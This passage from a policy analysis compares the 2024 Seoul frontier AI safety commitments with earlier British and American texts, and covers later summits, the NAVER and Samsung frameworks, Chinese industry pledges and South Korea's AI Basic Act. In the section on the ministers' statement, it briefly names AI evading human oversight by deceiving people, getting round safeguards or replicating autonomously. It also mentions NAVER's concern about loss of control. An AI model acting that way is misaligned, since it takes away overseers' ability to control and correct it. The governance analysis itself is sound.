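| I. Risk assessment | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | British guide: assess risks "before developing and deploying new models" | More discretion over assessment before training |
| II. Thresholds | Say when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model is | British guide: "pre-specify 'risk thresholds'" | Companies must give examples and explain how they chose the thresholds |
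| III. Mitigations | Explain how they will find and apply safeguards | British guide: "pre-commit to specific additional mitigations" | A method replaces safeguards chosen in advance |
| IV. Halt promise | Go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and otherwise not develop or deploy | OpenAI: limits on release and development, based on risk after safeguards | One company's rule becomes a joint promise |
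| V. Investment | Keep improving their ability to do all this | OpenAI: "continually improving" its tests | Companies also take account of international standards |
| VI. Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | British guide: "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms" | The guide's examples, such as approval by the board, disappear |
| VII. Transparency | Publish how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where that would do disproportionate harm | British guide: tell governments, and consider public summaries | Publication becomes the default |
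| VIII. Outsiders | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | British guide: "external verification" | An explanation replaces verification |

The Seoul commitments contain all six elements of a frontier safety framework in some form, which the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code did not. British officials had already assembled most of these elements in their 2023 guide, which presented them as options for companies. The main change in Seoul was that companies themselves made the commitments, and those that had never published a framework promised to write one.

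The preamble comes from a different source, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). In the preamble, the companies affirm eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. These are the eight American promises behind the Hiroshima code, in their original order. The Seoul text spells "organisations" with an s throughout, but the preamble has "incentivize" and "prioritize" with a z, probably because they were copied from the American text. The UK government also named the American commitments and the Hiroshima code among the agreements that the companies were building on. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the Seoul text is a combination, and the evidence for borrowing is about as strong as any in this field.

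#### The halt promise

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is stronger than its predecessors in one respect, because it has no exception for emergencies or reckless rivals. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 pledge had an exception for extreme emergencies.

But companies have other ways to avoid halting. Each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below it. The preamble also lets companies change how they meet the commitments, including the promise to halt, if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic gave an explanation when it dropped its general pledge to pause in 2026, which is arguably all the preamble requires.

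#### What counts as a threshold

A definition at the end of the text lets companies base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used, or other factors. The only other condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both OpenAI's capability levels and a maximum yearly probability of disaster would qualify.

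*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared capability and risk thresholds a month after the summit. Its example of a risk threshold is a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a threshold is set directly in terms of the harm society cares about, whereas a capability threshold is only a proxy for it. But to estimate the risk, an evaluator who has watched a model break into a practice network must still guess how criminals would use it. The paper therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

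Under Paragraph II, companies should also explain how they set their thresholds. OpenAI had done this in 2023, giving a short rationale for each risk level. Its rationale for the "high" level on biological and chemical weapons, for example, was that such a model would greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

#### The role of governments

Under paragraph II, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The UK government had already suggested setting thresholds in consultation with outsiders, including "relevant government authorities". The Seoul text added the word "home". It defines a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which gives each company a particular government to consult. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which the home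 government is a party.

In other respects, the Seoul text gives governments less than the British guide did. It omits the guide's two notices to the authorities, one when a model reaches a threshold and the other before release. Companies promise only to share more detailed information with trusted actors "as appropriate", so a government might help choose a threshold and never be told that a model had crossed it.

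Outside checks are weaker too, because a company can satisfy paragraph VIII by truthfully stating that no outsiders are involved. Governments already had reason to worry about outside access. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported in April 2024 that of the four major developers that agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, three had yet to do so.

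*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the Seoul commitments perhaps the best possible short of every company adopting a specific scaling policy. It also complained that hardly anyone checked what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt, but said regulation would have to accompany it.

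Some of the companies seem to have had other priorities. In the statements that the UK government published with the commitments, neither Cohere's chief executive nor Meta's Nick Clegg mentioned thresholds or halting. Cohere's chief executive named misinformation, data security and bias as pressing concerns, and Clegg praised open access to models.

### Why a Chinese company could sign

Zhipu AI signed the commitments on 21 May. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day, although its representatives were in Seoul and, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, took part in that day's discussions. MLex (2024) also reported that China attended but did not join the agreements.

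Zhipu's signature bound only the company, not the Chinese government, and the text gave foreign officials no say over Zhipu's models. Under the clause on home governments, Zhipu would discuss its thresholds with Chinese officials, just as OpenAI would discuss its own with American officials. Both governments can accept this arrangement even though they distrust each other. Zhipu is unlikely to have signed against the Chinese government's wishes, so its signature suggests at least that Chinese officials did not object to companies having thresholds.

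China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The Bletchley Declaration left each country free to classify risks in its own way. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds together, share test data through their AI safety institutes and collaborate on testing guidelines. China may have had more to lose from signing the Seoul statement, or the hosts may never have expected it to sign. Neither government gave a reason in its published statements.

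The law firm Freshfields observed in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that the signatories of most of the Seoul texts were Western-allied democracies. That is true of the two texts from the leaders' session on 21 May, signed by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. In the Seoul Declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they endorsed a risk-based approach and rules that work across borders, and took note of the companies' commitments. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they planned to link their AI safety institutes in a network. A wider group, including Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed the ministers' statement, so a shared political system can't explain who signed it.

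### What the ministers undertook

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the nearest that governments have come to joint thresholds for frontier AI. Its signatories were the EU and these 27 countries:

- in Europe: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UK;
- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
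- in the Middle East and Africa: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates;
- in the Americas: Canada, Chile, Mexico and the US.

They included the home government of every company that had signed the day before, except Zhipu.

Ministers named two abilities that could pose severe risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. That last phrase was METR's and had already appeared in the British guide. Now 27 countries had signed a text containing it, though very few of them employed anyone who had tested a model for that ability.

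Neither description is a usable threshold. Ministers didn't say how much help was "meaningful", and neither had the companies in their own frameworks. Ministers also left out cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Anthropic both covered them.

The ministers' undertaking was cautious and did not commit them to adopting any proposal. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government's press release described the same text as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had not called the thresholds "shared".

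Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, said in that release that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the level at which risks become severe. Crossing a country's threshold would therefore have no consequence by itself.

The companies' text offered a way to do that through its clause on international agreements. Suppose the 27 governments had agreed in Paris that, without safeguards, risk is severe once a model lets someone who has taken a single biology course make a known pathogen. Cohere's home government, Canada, would have been a party. If the agreement counted as relevant, Cohere should have brought its threshold into line, as should Google, Mistral and Samsung. Zhipu would have had no such reason to change its threshold. Without such an agreement, each company could keep choosing its own level, as the first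 three developers had done when they placed the amateur weapon-maker at different levels of their scales. The existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons still applied, but they don't specify how capable an AI model may be.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

Ministers did not adopt any thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the progress made at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not include the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready.

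Thresholds did come up elsewhere in Paris, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD convened a meeting of experts. The OECD had already run an expert survey and a public consultation on the subject. The participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries and staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. The organisers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, shows how little governments had settled in the nine months since Seoul. It lists as open questions how to measure each type of threshold, how to stop developers from gaming it, and what to do when a model crosses one.

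A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of countries, this time including both the US and China, endorsed a declaration that is mostly about access to AI and its use for development. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, left much of the safety work to voluntary measures by industry, and set no threshold for severe risk.

The United Nations had by then started its own process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. It asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the evidence on a dangerous ability but can't tell states what thresholds to set. The Dialogue was to produce a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated text. Delegates could argue for thresholds,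 or for the binding "red lines" that some scientists and former politicians were campaigning for, but the meeting had no mandate to adopt either.

| State text | Wording on thresholds | US signed | China signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None; each country may classify risks itself | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | Yes | No |
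| Paris, February 2025 | None; "note the voluntary commitments" | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China have not both signed any text that mentions thresholds. Four texts are too few to prove that thresholds kept either country from signing, and the United States plainly had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

### Why the thresholds never came

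Before the Paris summit, the British ministers who negotiated the Seoul texts lost office in July 2024, and a new American administration took over in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A common threshold would have meant little without the United States, where 11 of the 20 signatory companies had their headquarters, so these political changes largely explain the outcome in Paris.

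The change of government explains the British position less well. Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The new government had also kept the list of company signatories open and sent its institute to discuss thresholds with the OECD. Changes of government after May 2024 also can't explain why ministers chose such noncommittal words in the first place.

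The risks of frontier models were hard to measure from the start. The experts in Paris used American aviation rules as a comparison. These limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can set such a figure because they have decades of flights and component failures to study. Frontier models change every few months, have caused few recorded disasters and can do thousands of different things. Some participants in Paris objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

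That is a good reason for having no numerical risk threshold, but it doesn't justify having no threshold at all. Companies had been writing capability thresholds in words since 2023, and ministers in Seoul had already named two abilities to start from. Governments could have agreed on a description of a dangerous level and left the tests for later, as Anthropic did with biological weapons. Better measurement wouldn't have settled the matter either. The experts in Paris stressed that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgement, and that using a number can hide this.

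Governments may also have been willing to regulate their own developers but not to let other governments help set the limits. The Seoul texts are consistent with this, since ministers spoke of managing models "in our respective jurisdictions" and companies were to consult their home governments. American officials said something close to this in September 2025, when they told the UN that they rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A general unwillingness to bind their own companies fits the evidence less well, because most of the 27 countries had no frontier developer to protect, and several places that do have them, including California, New York and South Korea, later passed binding rules.

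Without the negotiating records, we cannot tell how much each of these reasons mattered. Only the reluctance to share the decision applies equally to May 2024 and to everything since. South Korea's record is also consistent with that reluctance. Seven months after hosting the ministers who planned to identify thresholds together, it passed its own AI law, and it later set the law's compute threshold by domestic decree.

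## What the Korean and Chinese signatories published

Two South Korean companies and three Chinese ones signed the Seoul commitments, which committed them to publishing a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk. NAVER published a partial framework within a month, but in 2026 it moved to a policy about consumer services. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on household devices. Independent trackers have found no framework from the three Chinese companies, although all three signed a Chinese industry pledge with a name similar to that of the Seoul commitments.

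### NAVER's two risks and its matrix

NAVER is a South Korean search company that builds the HyperCLOVA X language models. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), first published on 17 June, deals with two risks, and NAVER has a separate tool for each. "Loss of control" means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". "Misuse" means people using a system for harmful purposes, such as making biochemical weapons.

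NAVER sorts AI into three levels when assessing the risk of loss of control. It sets no evaluation schedule for "hyperscale" AI, the lowest level. It aims to evaluate "frontier" AI, the most capable systems that exist or will soon exist, every three months, or earlier if performance has grown sixfold. It suggests using training computation as a rough measure of performance. NAVER will decide how to evaluate "future" AI once such systems exist.

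It isn't clear which level HyperCLOVA X belongs to. In a blog post that August, NAVER (2024) called it both a frontier model and the third hyperscale generative model in the world. The first label would require quarterly tests, but the second would require none. NAVER also promises to look for "signs of alarm" but doesn't describe any or say what it would do if it found one.

The tool for misuse is more complete. It classifies systems by their purpose and by how much they need safety guardrails, and each combination leads to a decision.

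| Purpose of the system | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Under NAVER's framework, for example, if testers find that a public chatbot gives useful advice on making a toxin, the company should withhold the chatbot until filters block that advice. A tool that helps chemists design compounds would go only to authorised users, and NAVER would not deploy it at all if it had a high need for guardrails. NAVER does not explain what makes that need high rather than low. Staff from several teams identify the risks, and a working group chooses which to pass to the board or its risk committee for a decision.

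### What NAVER borrowed

The testing schedule is the best evidence of borrowing. It uses intervals of three months and sixfold, an arbitrary pair of numbers that Google DeepMind had published exactly a month earlier. Anthropic's interval was fourfold, so Google DeepMind is the most likely source.

The surviving English edition may differ from what NAVER wrote in June 2024. Its cover names the company's AI Safety Center, which NAVER set up only in March 2026, so at least the cover has changed since 2024. However, NAVER described the same quarterly tests and sixfold trigger in its press release on the framework.

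NAVER appears to have devised the matrix itself. The American frameworks assess what a model can do, whereas NAVER starts with what a system is for. This works for specialised products but less well for general models, which can contain the same dangerous knowledge. NAVER responds by withholding "special-use capabilities" from general users. Its resulting promise to hold back therefore covers only deployment, while the Seoul promise also covers development.

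NAVER also added a Korean element by training and testing its models with Korean datasets, because it believes safety depends partly on local culture. It offers to help other countries build "safe sovereign AI". This is localisation in Acharya's sense, and it also gives NAVER a service to sell. In April 2024 the company held a public contest to provoke language models into harmful answers in seven areas, which included bias, disinformation and cyberattacks but not biochemical weapons or loss of control.

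The framework is what Dolowitz and Marsh call a combination, since its testing schedule was probably taken from Google DeepMind and its decision procedure was written in-house.

### The 2026 version

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, calls the 2024 document the "Beta". NAVER now classifies risks by whom they affect (users, other members of society or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what they threaten (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). It then rates each service by its field, its breadth of use and its likely impact.

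NAVER applies its strictest treatment to high-impact services in its "special domain", which it takes from the AI Basic Act's use-based category of high-impact AI. It assesses the impact of these services before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards. In 2024 the equivalent corner of the matrix was marked "Do not deploy". The new version builds on the old misuse risks but doesn't mention loss of control, the three-month cycle or the sixfold trigger. NAVER says it checks whether a service meets its safety standards, but doesn't commit to any particular action if the service fails.

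Lee So-Hyun (2026) reported NAVER's reasons in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*. Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, said the task had grown from making one model safe to designing services that combine several models for tens of millions of people. This is a good reason to add rules for services, because NAVER can't manage the risks of a service built partly on other companies' models by testing only its own. But it doesn't explain why NAVER had to remove its explicit rules for frontier models, particularly as it is introducing agents that act on users' behalf.

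### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers "on-device" AI, meaning models that run directly on consumer electronics. Samsung says it tests each model against public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness. It also runs red-team exercises in an isolated environment. If these reveal a weakness, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators plan a second assessment.

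These steps are sensible for products such as phones and refrigerators. Samsung doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or large general-purpose models, and it sets no thresholds. METR counts NAVER's framework among the published ones but lists Samsung's separately.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* page says that the company joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and that announcing its framework helped to fulfil that pledge, so Samsung may not have been trying to meet the frontier commitments. Companies signed the business pledge on 22 May, a day after the frontier commitments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. The pledge's signatories included Kakao, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, none of which signed the frontier commitments. They promised, among other things, to work with AI safety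 institutes and to identify AI-generated content. Samsung signed both texts and may have conflated them, since it was the frontier signatories who had promised a framework in time for the Paris summit.

| Element | NAVER, 2024 | NAVER, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier AI for loss of control; any AI system for misuse | AI services, whoever built the models | AI on consumer devices |
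| Thresholds | "High" or "low" need for guardrails, undefined | "High" or "low" impact, undefined | None |
| Testing | Every three months or at sixfold performance | Before and after launch, according to impact | Benchmarks and red-teaming for each model |
| Safeguards | Depend on purpose and need for guardrails | Rise with expected impact | Fixes for the weaknesses found |
| Halt promise | Deployment only | None | None |
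| Publication and outside checks | Framework public; universities and users as partners | Progress reports; advice from independent experts | Framework public; no outside checks |

### The Chinese signatories' record

On 6 December 2025, METR still listed Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had published no framework. That is the latest check for MiniMax and 01.AI, so either could have published one since.

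Z.ai (Zhipu) later gave conflicting answers about whether it had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a questionnaire. In answers released in July 2025, the company described its framework as published, with implementation in progress (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A year later, in the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), it chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The reviewers, whose evidence ran to 3 June 2026, also found none. The company might have had a different document in mind in 2025, but its later answer deserves more trust because it goes against the company's own interest and agrees with METR.

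Some of Zhipu's other answers describe parts of a framework. In 2025 it said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but it has not published such a threshold. It also said it had fine-tuned its model on dangerous tasks in several areas, including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, to see how harmful the model could become. For its 2026 model it claimed such testing in at most two areas and ticked only one, which covers both deceptive alignment and autonomy. But it reported a full emergency drill within the past year, which it had not claimed in 2025.

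So Z.ai may test for severe dangers even though it hasn't published a framework. Outsiders can't tell what test result would make it stop, and its models are now powerful enough for that to matter. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one anyone can download) when Z.ai released it on 16 June.

Some signatories outside China also failed to publish policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies that December: nine of the 11 American signatories, one of the two Korean, one of the two Emirati, and Canada's Cohere. France's Mistral, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates had published nothing. Only three signatories were Chinese, so their absence from the count is little evidence of why they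 held back. Inclusion in the count shows only that a company has a published policy. NAVER was included for its 2024 framework, which doesn't define any dangerous abilities.

### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). China's industry ministry guides the Alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs its secretariat. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and two state telecoms companies. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the Seoul list about two months later.

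The Chinese text has six commitments. Set against the eight paragraphs agreed in Seoul, it matches some and leaves out others.

| Seoul paragraph | Nearest Chinese commitment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | I and II: manage risk throughout a system's life; red-team models before release or update | No mention of severe risks; tests focus on reasoning and on uses such as medicine and finance |
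| II. Thresholds | I: set "realistic safety risk baselines" | No intolerable level, examples or explanation required |
| III. Mitigations | I: set out how to identify and reduce risks | Adds safety measures for open-source releases |
| IV. Halt promise | None | Missing |
| V. Investment | Preamble: keep improving the approach | No investment promised |
| VI. Accountability | I: name a leader and set up specialised teams | More specific than Seoul |
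| VII. Transparency | V: disclose safety measures, capabilities and limits | No framework to publish |
| VIII. Outsiders | Preamble: accept oversight by "all stakeholders" | No account of how outsiders take part |

Commitments III and IV, on protecting data and infrastructure, have no counterpart among Seoul's numbered paragraphs. In Commitment VI, the signatories promise to research risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

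The closest term to a threshold in the 2025 revision of the commitments is "baseline". The Chinese phrase, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, means safety risk baselines "that fit actual needs". A company could satisfy this with a minimum score on a test for offensive content, and nothing requires it to choose a level of danger or to stop if it reaches that level.

### Whether the Chinese text came from Seoul

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing similar promises and sometimes identical language. He also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political vocabulary, because an idea with Chinese roots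 has more lasting legitimacy there.

The timing and the channel make borrowing plausible, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing from Seoul than Singer suggests. The closest matches are red-teaming, reporting what a model can and can't do, and using AI on society's most pressing challenges. All three were already in the White House commitments and the G7 code, so Chinese drafters need not have taken them from the Seoul preamble. The Chinese text lacks the parts that were new in Seoul, the thresholds and the promise to halt.

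The pledge follows an older Chinese form. Singer himself notes that the Alliance organised a "self-discipline" pledge on AI in 2019 and 2020. CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), traces the think tank's current guidance for industry to its own publications from 2021 onwards. CAICT has reason to stress domestic origins, because they lend the legitimacy that Singer describes, but the earlier pledge did exist well before Seoul. The later pledge most likely combined a familiar Chinese instrument with wording that had circulated internationally since 2023.

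Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have seemed too restrictive. Singer may be right, but officials can't have been completely opposed to thresholds, because MiniMax and 01.AI accepted them on paper two months later, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for frontier risks in July 2025.

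### The 2025 revision and the disclosures

On 26 July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners presented a revised text, the CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", but drops the earlier phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. NAVER likewise kept misuse and dropped loss of control a year later. The revision still includes no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to halt.

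In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found it notable that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader replied below the article that the new text was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first commitments, and linked to a CAICT page. The published text partly supports the first point, because it is written on behalf of the network's members and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

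If the disclosures are as the reader described, they would show that signatories have followed up on the domestic pledge to some extent, but they would not be safety frameworks of the kind promised in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud in 2026 either. CAICT has said it will work with the signatories on further disclosure and testing. Independent tests would be more informative than companies' descriptions of themselves.

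### A substitute for Seoul or a separate pledge

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments. The Chinese commitments can't replace the Seoul ones, because a company could keep every Chinese commitment without defining what level of risk is intolerable, which the Seoul commitments require. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments soon after signing the Chinese ones, so officials probably didn't intend the Chinese commitments to keep companies from joining.

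For companies that never signed in Seoul, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, the domestic pledge may work as a substitute. It lets them point to a safety pledge that foreign observers compare with the Seoul commitments, while committing them to less. Singer counted the two texts together when he observed that most companies building powerful generative models had signed one or the other. His count is accurate but generous, because it gives a promise to halt about the same weight as a promise to appoint a safety team.

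The domestic pledge may still matter more inside China. According to Singer, the Alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators draw on the new commitments in the same way, Chinese developers could face binding duties on safety teams, testing, data and infrastructure, but no threshold at which they must stop.

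## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety duties for the largest models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act is mostly about promoting the AI industry, but Article 32 sets safety duties for companies with the largest models. Companies cannot opt out of these duties, whereas NAVER was able to drop the testing schedule from its own framework when it rewrote it. Article 32 relies mainly on a compute threshold, an idea Korean officials probably took from foreign lawmakers rather than AI developers. Neither the article nor its decree contains a capability threshold or a promise to halt.

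### Three tests and three duties

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates Article 32 and traces its history. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who serves on the presidential council for AI strategy and wants parliament to amend the Act, so the account is well informed but not neutral. Once the computation used to train an AI system reaches the level in a presidential decree, the company responsible must:

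- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a risk management system that monitors safety accidents and responds to them;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

Article 24 of the decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if a system meets this threshold, uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights.

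A developer can calculate whether a model meets the first test, but the other two require judgement. What counts as state of the art depends on what competitors are doing, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might leave the Korean category as its methods age, just as older models drop out of the British definition of frontier AI.

The wording about life, physical safety and basic rights almost repeats the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which suggests that officials reused Korean legal language. The wording also makes the rule partly circular, because a company has to judge how dangerous its system is to find out whether it must assess the danger. A company can ask the ministry under Article 33 to confirm whether a product counts as high-impact AI, but Article 32 has no such procedure.

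### Whether any model qualifies

In January 2026, 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported that the government said no model anywhere met the standard. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported that the government said virtually none did.

That is hard to reconcile with the estimates Park cites from the research group Epoch AI, which are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. Park calls such figures speculative, but the Grok 4 estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. The government may have meant that no model passed all three tests, which is consistent with the press reports.

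Park found in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so Article 32 applied to none of them. If it applied to any companies at that point, they were American.

The Act requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country if it meets a size threshold, such as averaging more than a million Korean users a day. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists submitting the Article 32 results among the representative's tasks.

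### Penalties and the grace period

The ministry can order a company to correct or stop a breach, and fine it up to 30 million won if it ignores a corrective order (민, 곽 and 조, 2026, *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*). Park converts that to about $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. A public order from a government would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

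The ministry is also refraining from investigations and fines for at least the first year. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) reports exceptions for cases such as fatal accidents and serious human rights violations. A company that ignored Article 32 in 2026 would therefore be breaking the law with little risk of a penalty.

Officials have acknowledged that the Act is unfinished. In December 2024, the chair of the parliamentary committee that cleared the bill compared it to a vehicle setting off with its doors open. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, made the same comparison in January 2026 and said he didn't think the Act was perfect, SBS reported.

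Against the six elements of a frontier safety framework, the Korean rules look thin.

| Element | Article 32 and Article 24 of the decree |
|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems that pass all three tests |
| Thresholds | 10^26 FLOP and a description of serious risk, but no capability threshold |
| Testing | A duty to assess risks, with no required tests or intervals |
| Safeguards | A duty to reduce risks, with no levels |
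| Halt promise | None |
| Publication and outside checks | Results go to the ministry, with no duty to publish them or use outside testers |

The ministry's power to stop a breach is a poor substitute for a developer's promise to halt. Suppose a company finds that its model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, adds a weak filter, reports this to the ministry and releases the model. The ministry could object that the company hadn't reduced the risk enough, but Article 32 doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the same test result would have delayed the release until specified safeguards were ready.

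### The history of the 10^26 figure

The Ministry of Science and ICT explained its choice of threshold in the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it opened for comment in November 2025. It said it had considered advances in AI technology and regulation overseas, such as the U.S. standard of 10^26. An attachment adds that the EU's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. The ministry did not cite any company's framework.

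The American figure became official in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the federal standard no longer existed when the Korean ministry cited an American standard.

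California's legislature used the number in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The state later adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same number and took effect three weeks before the Korean Act.

One possible link to the developers is the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, which gave the same figure as an example three months before Biden's order. But 10^26 was also the first power of ten above the computation used to train the largest models of the time, so American officials could easily have chosen it themselves. The first three developers' frameworks set no absolute computation threshold.

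The ministry cited the EU and California thresholds and chose the higher of the two. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is over the European threshold but uses only half the computation needed to reach the Korean one. The higher threshold fits the ministry's stated policy of promoting AI and regulating only as much as necessary.

#### The wording of the duties

Park describes the Korean Act as modelled on the EU's AI Act but less stringent, and matches its Article 32 with the EU's Articles 53 and 55, which cover general-purpose models. Much like Article 32, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also requires them to carry out adversarial testing and protect their models against theft, neither of which Article 32 mentions.

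The phrase about managing risks throughout a system's life is weaker evidence of where the Act's wording came from, because the G7 code's first action is nearly the same and such language is common in risk management generally.

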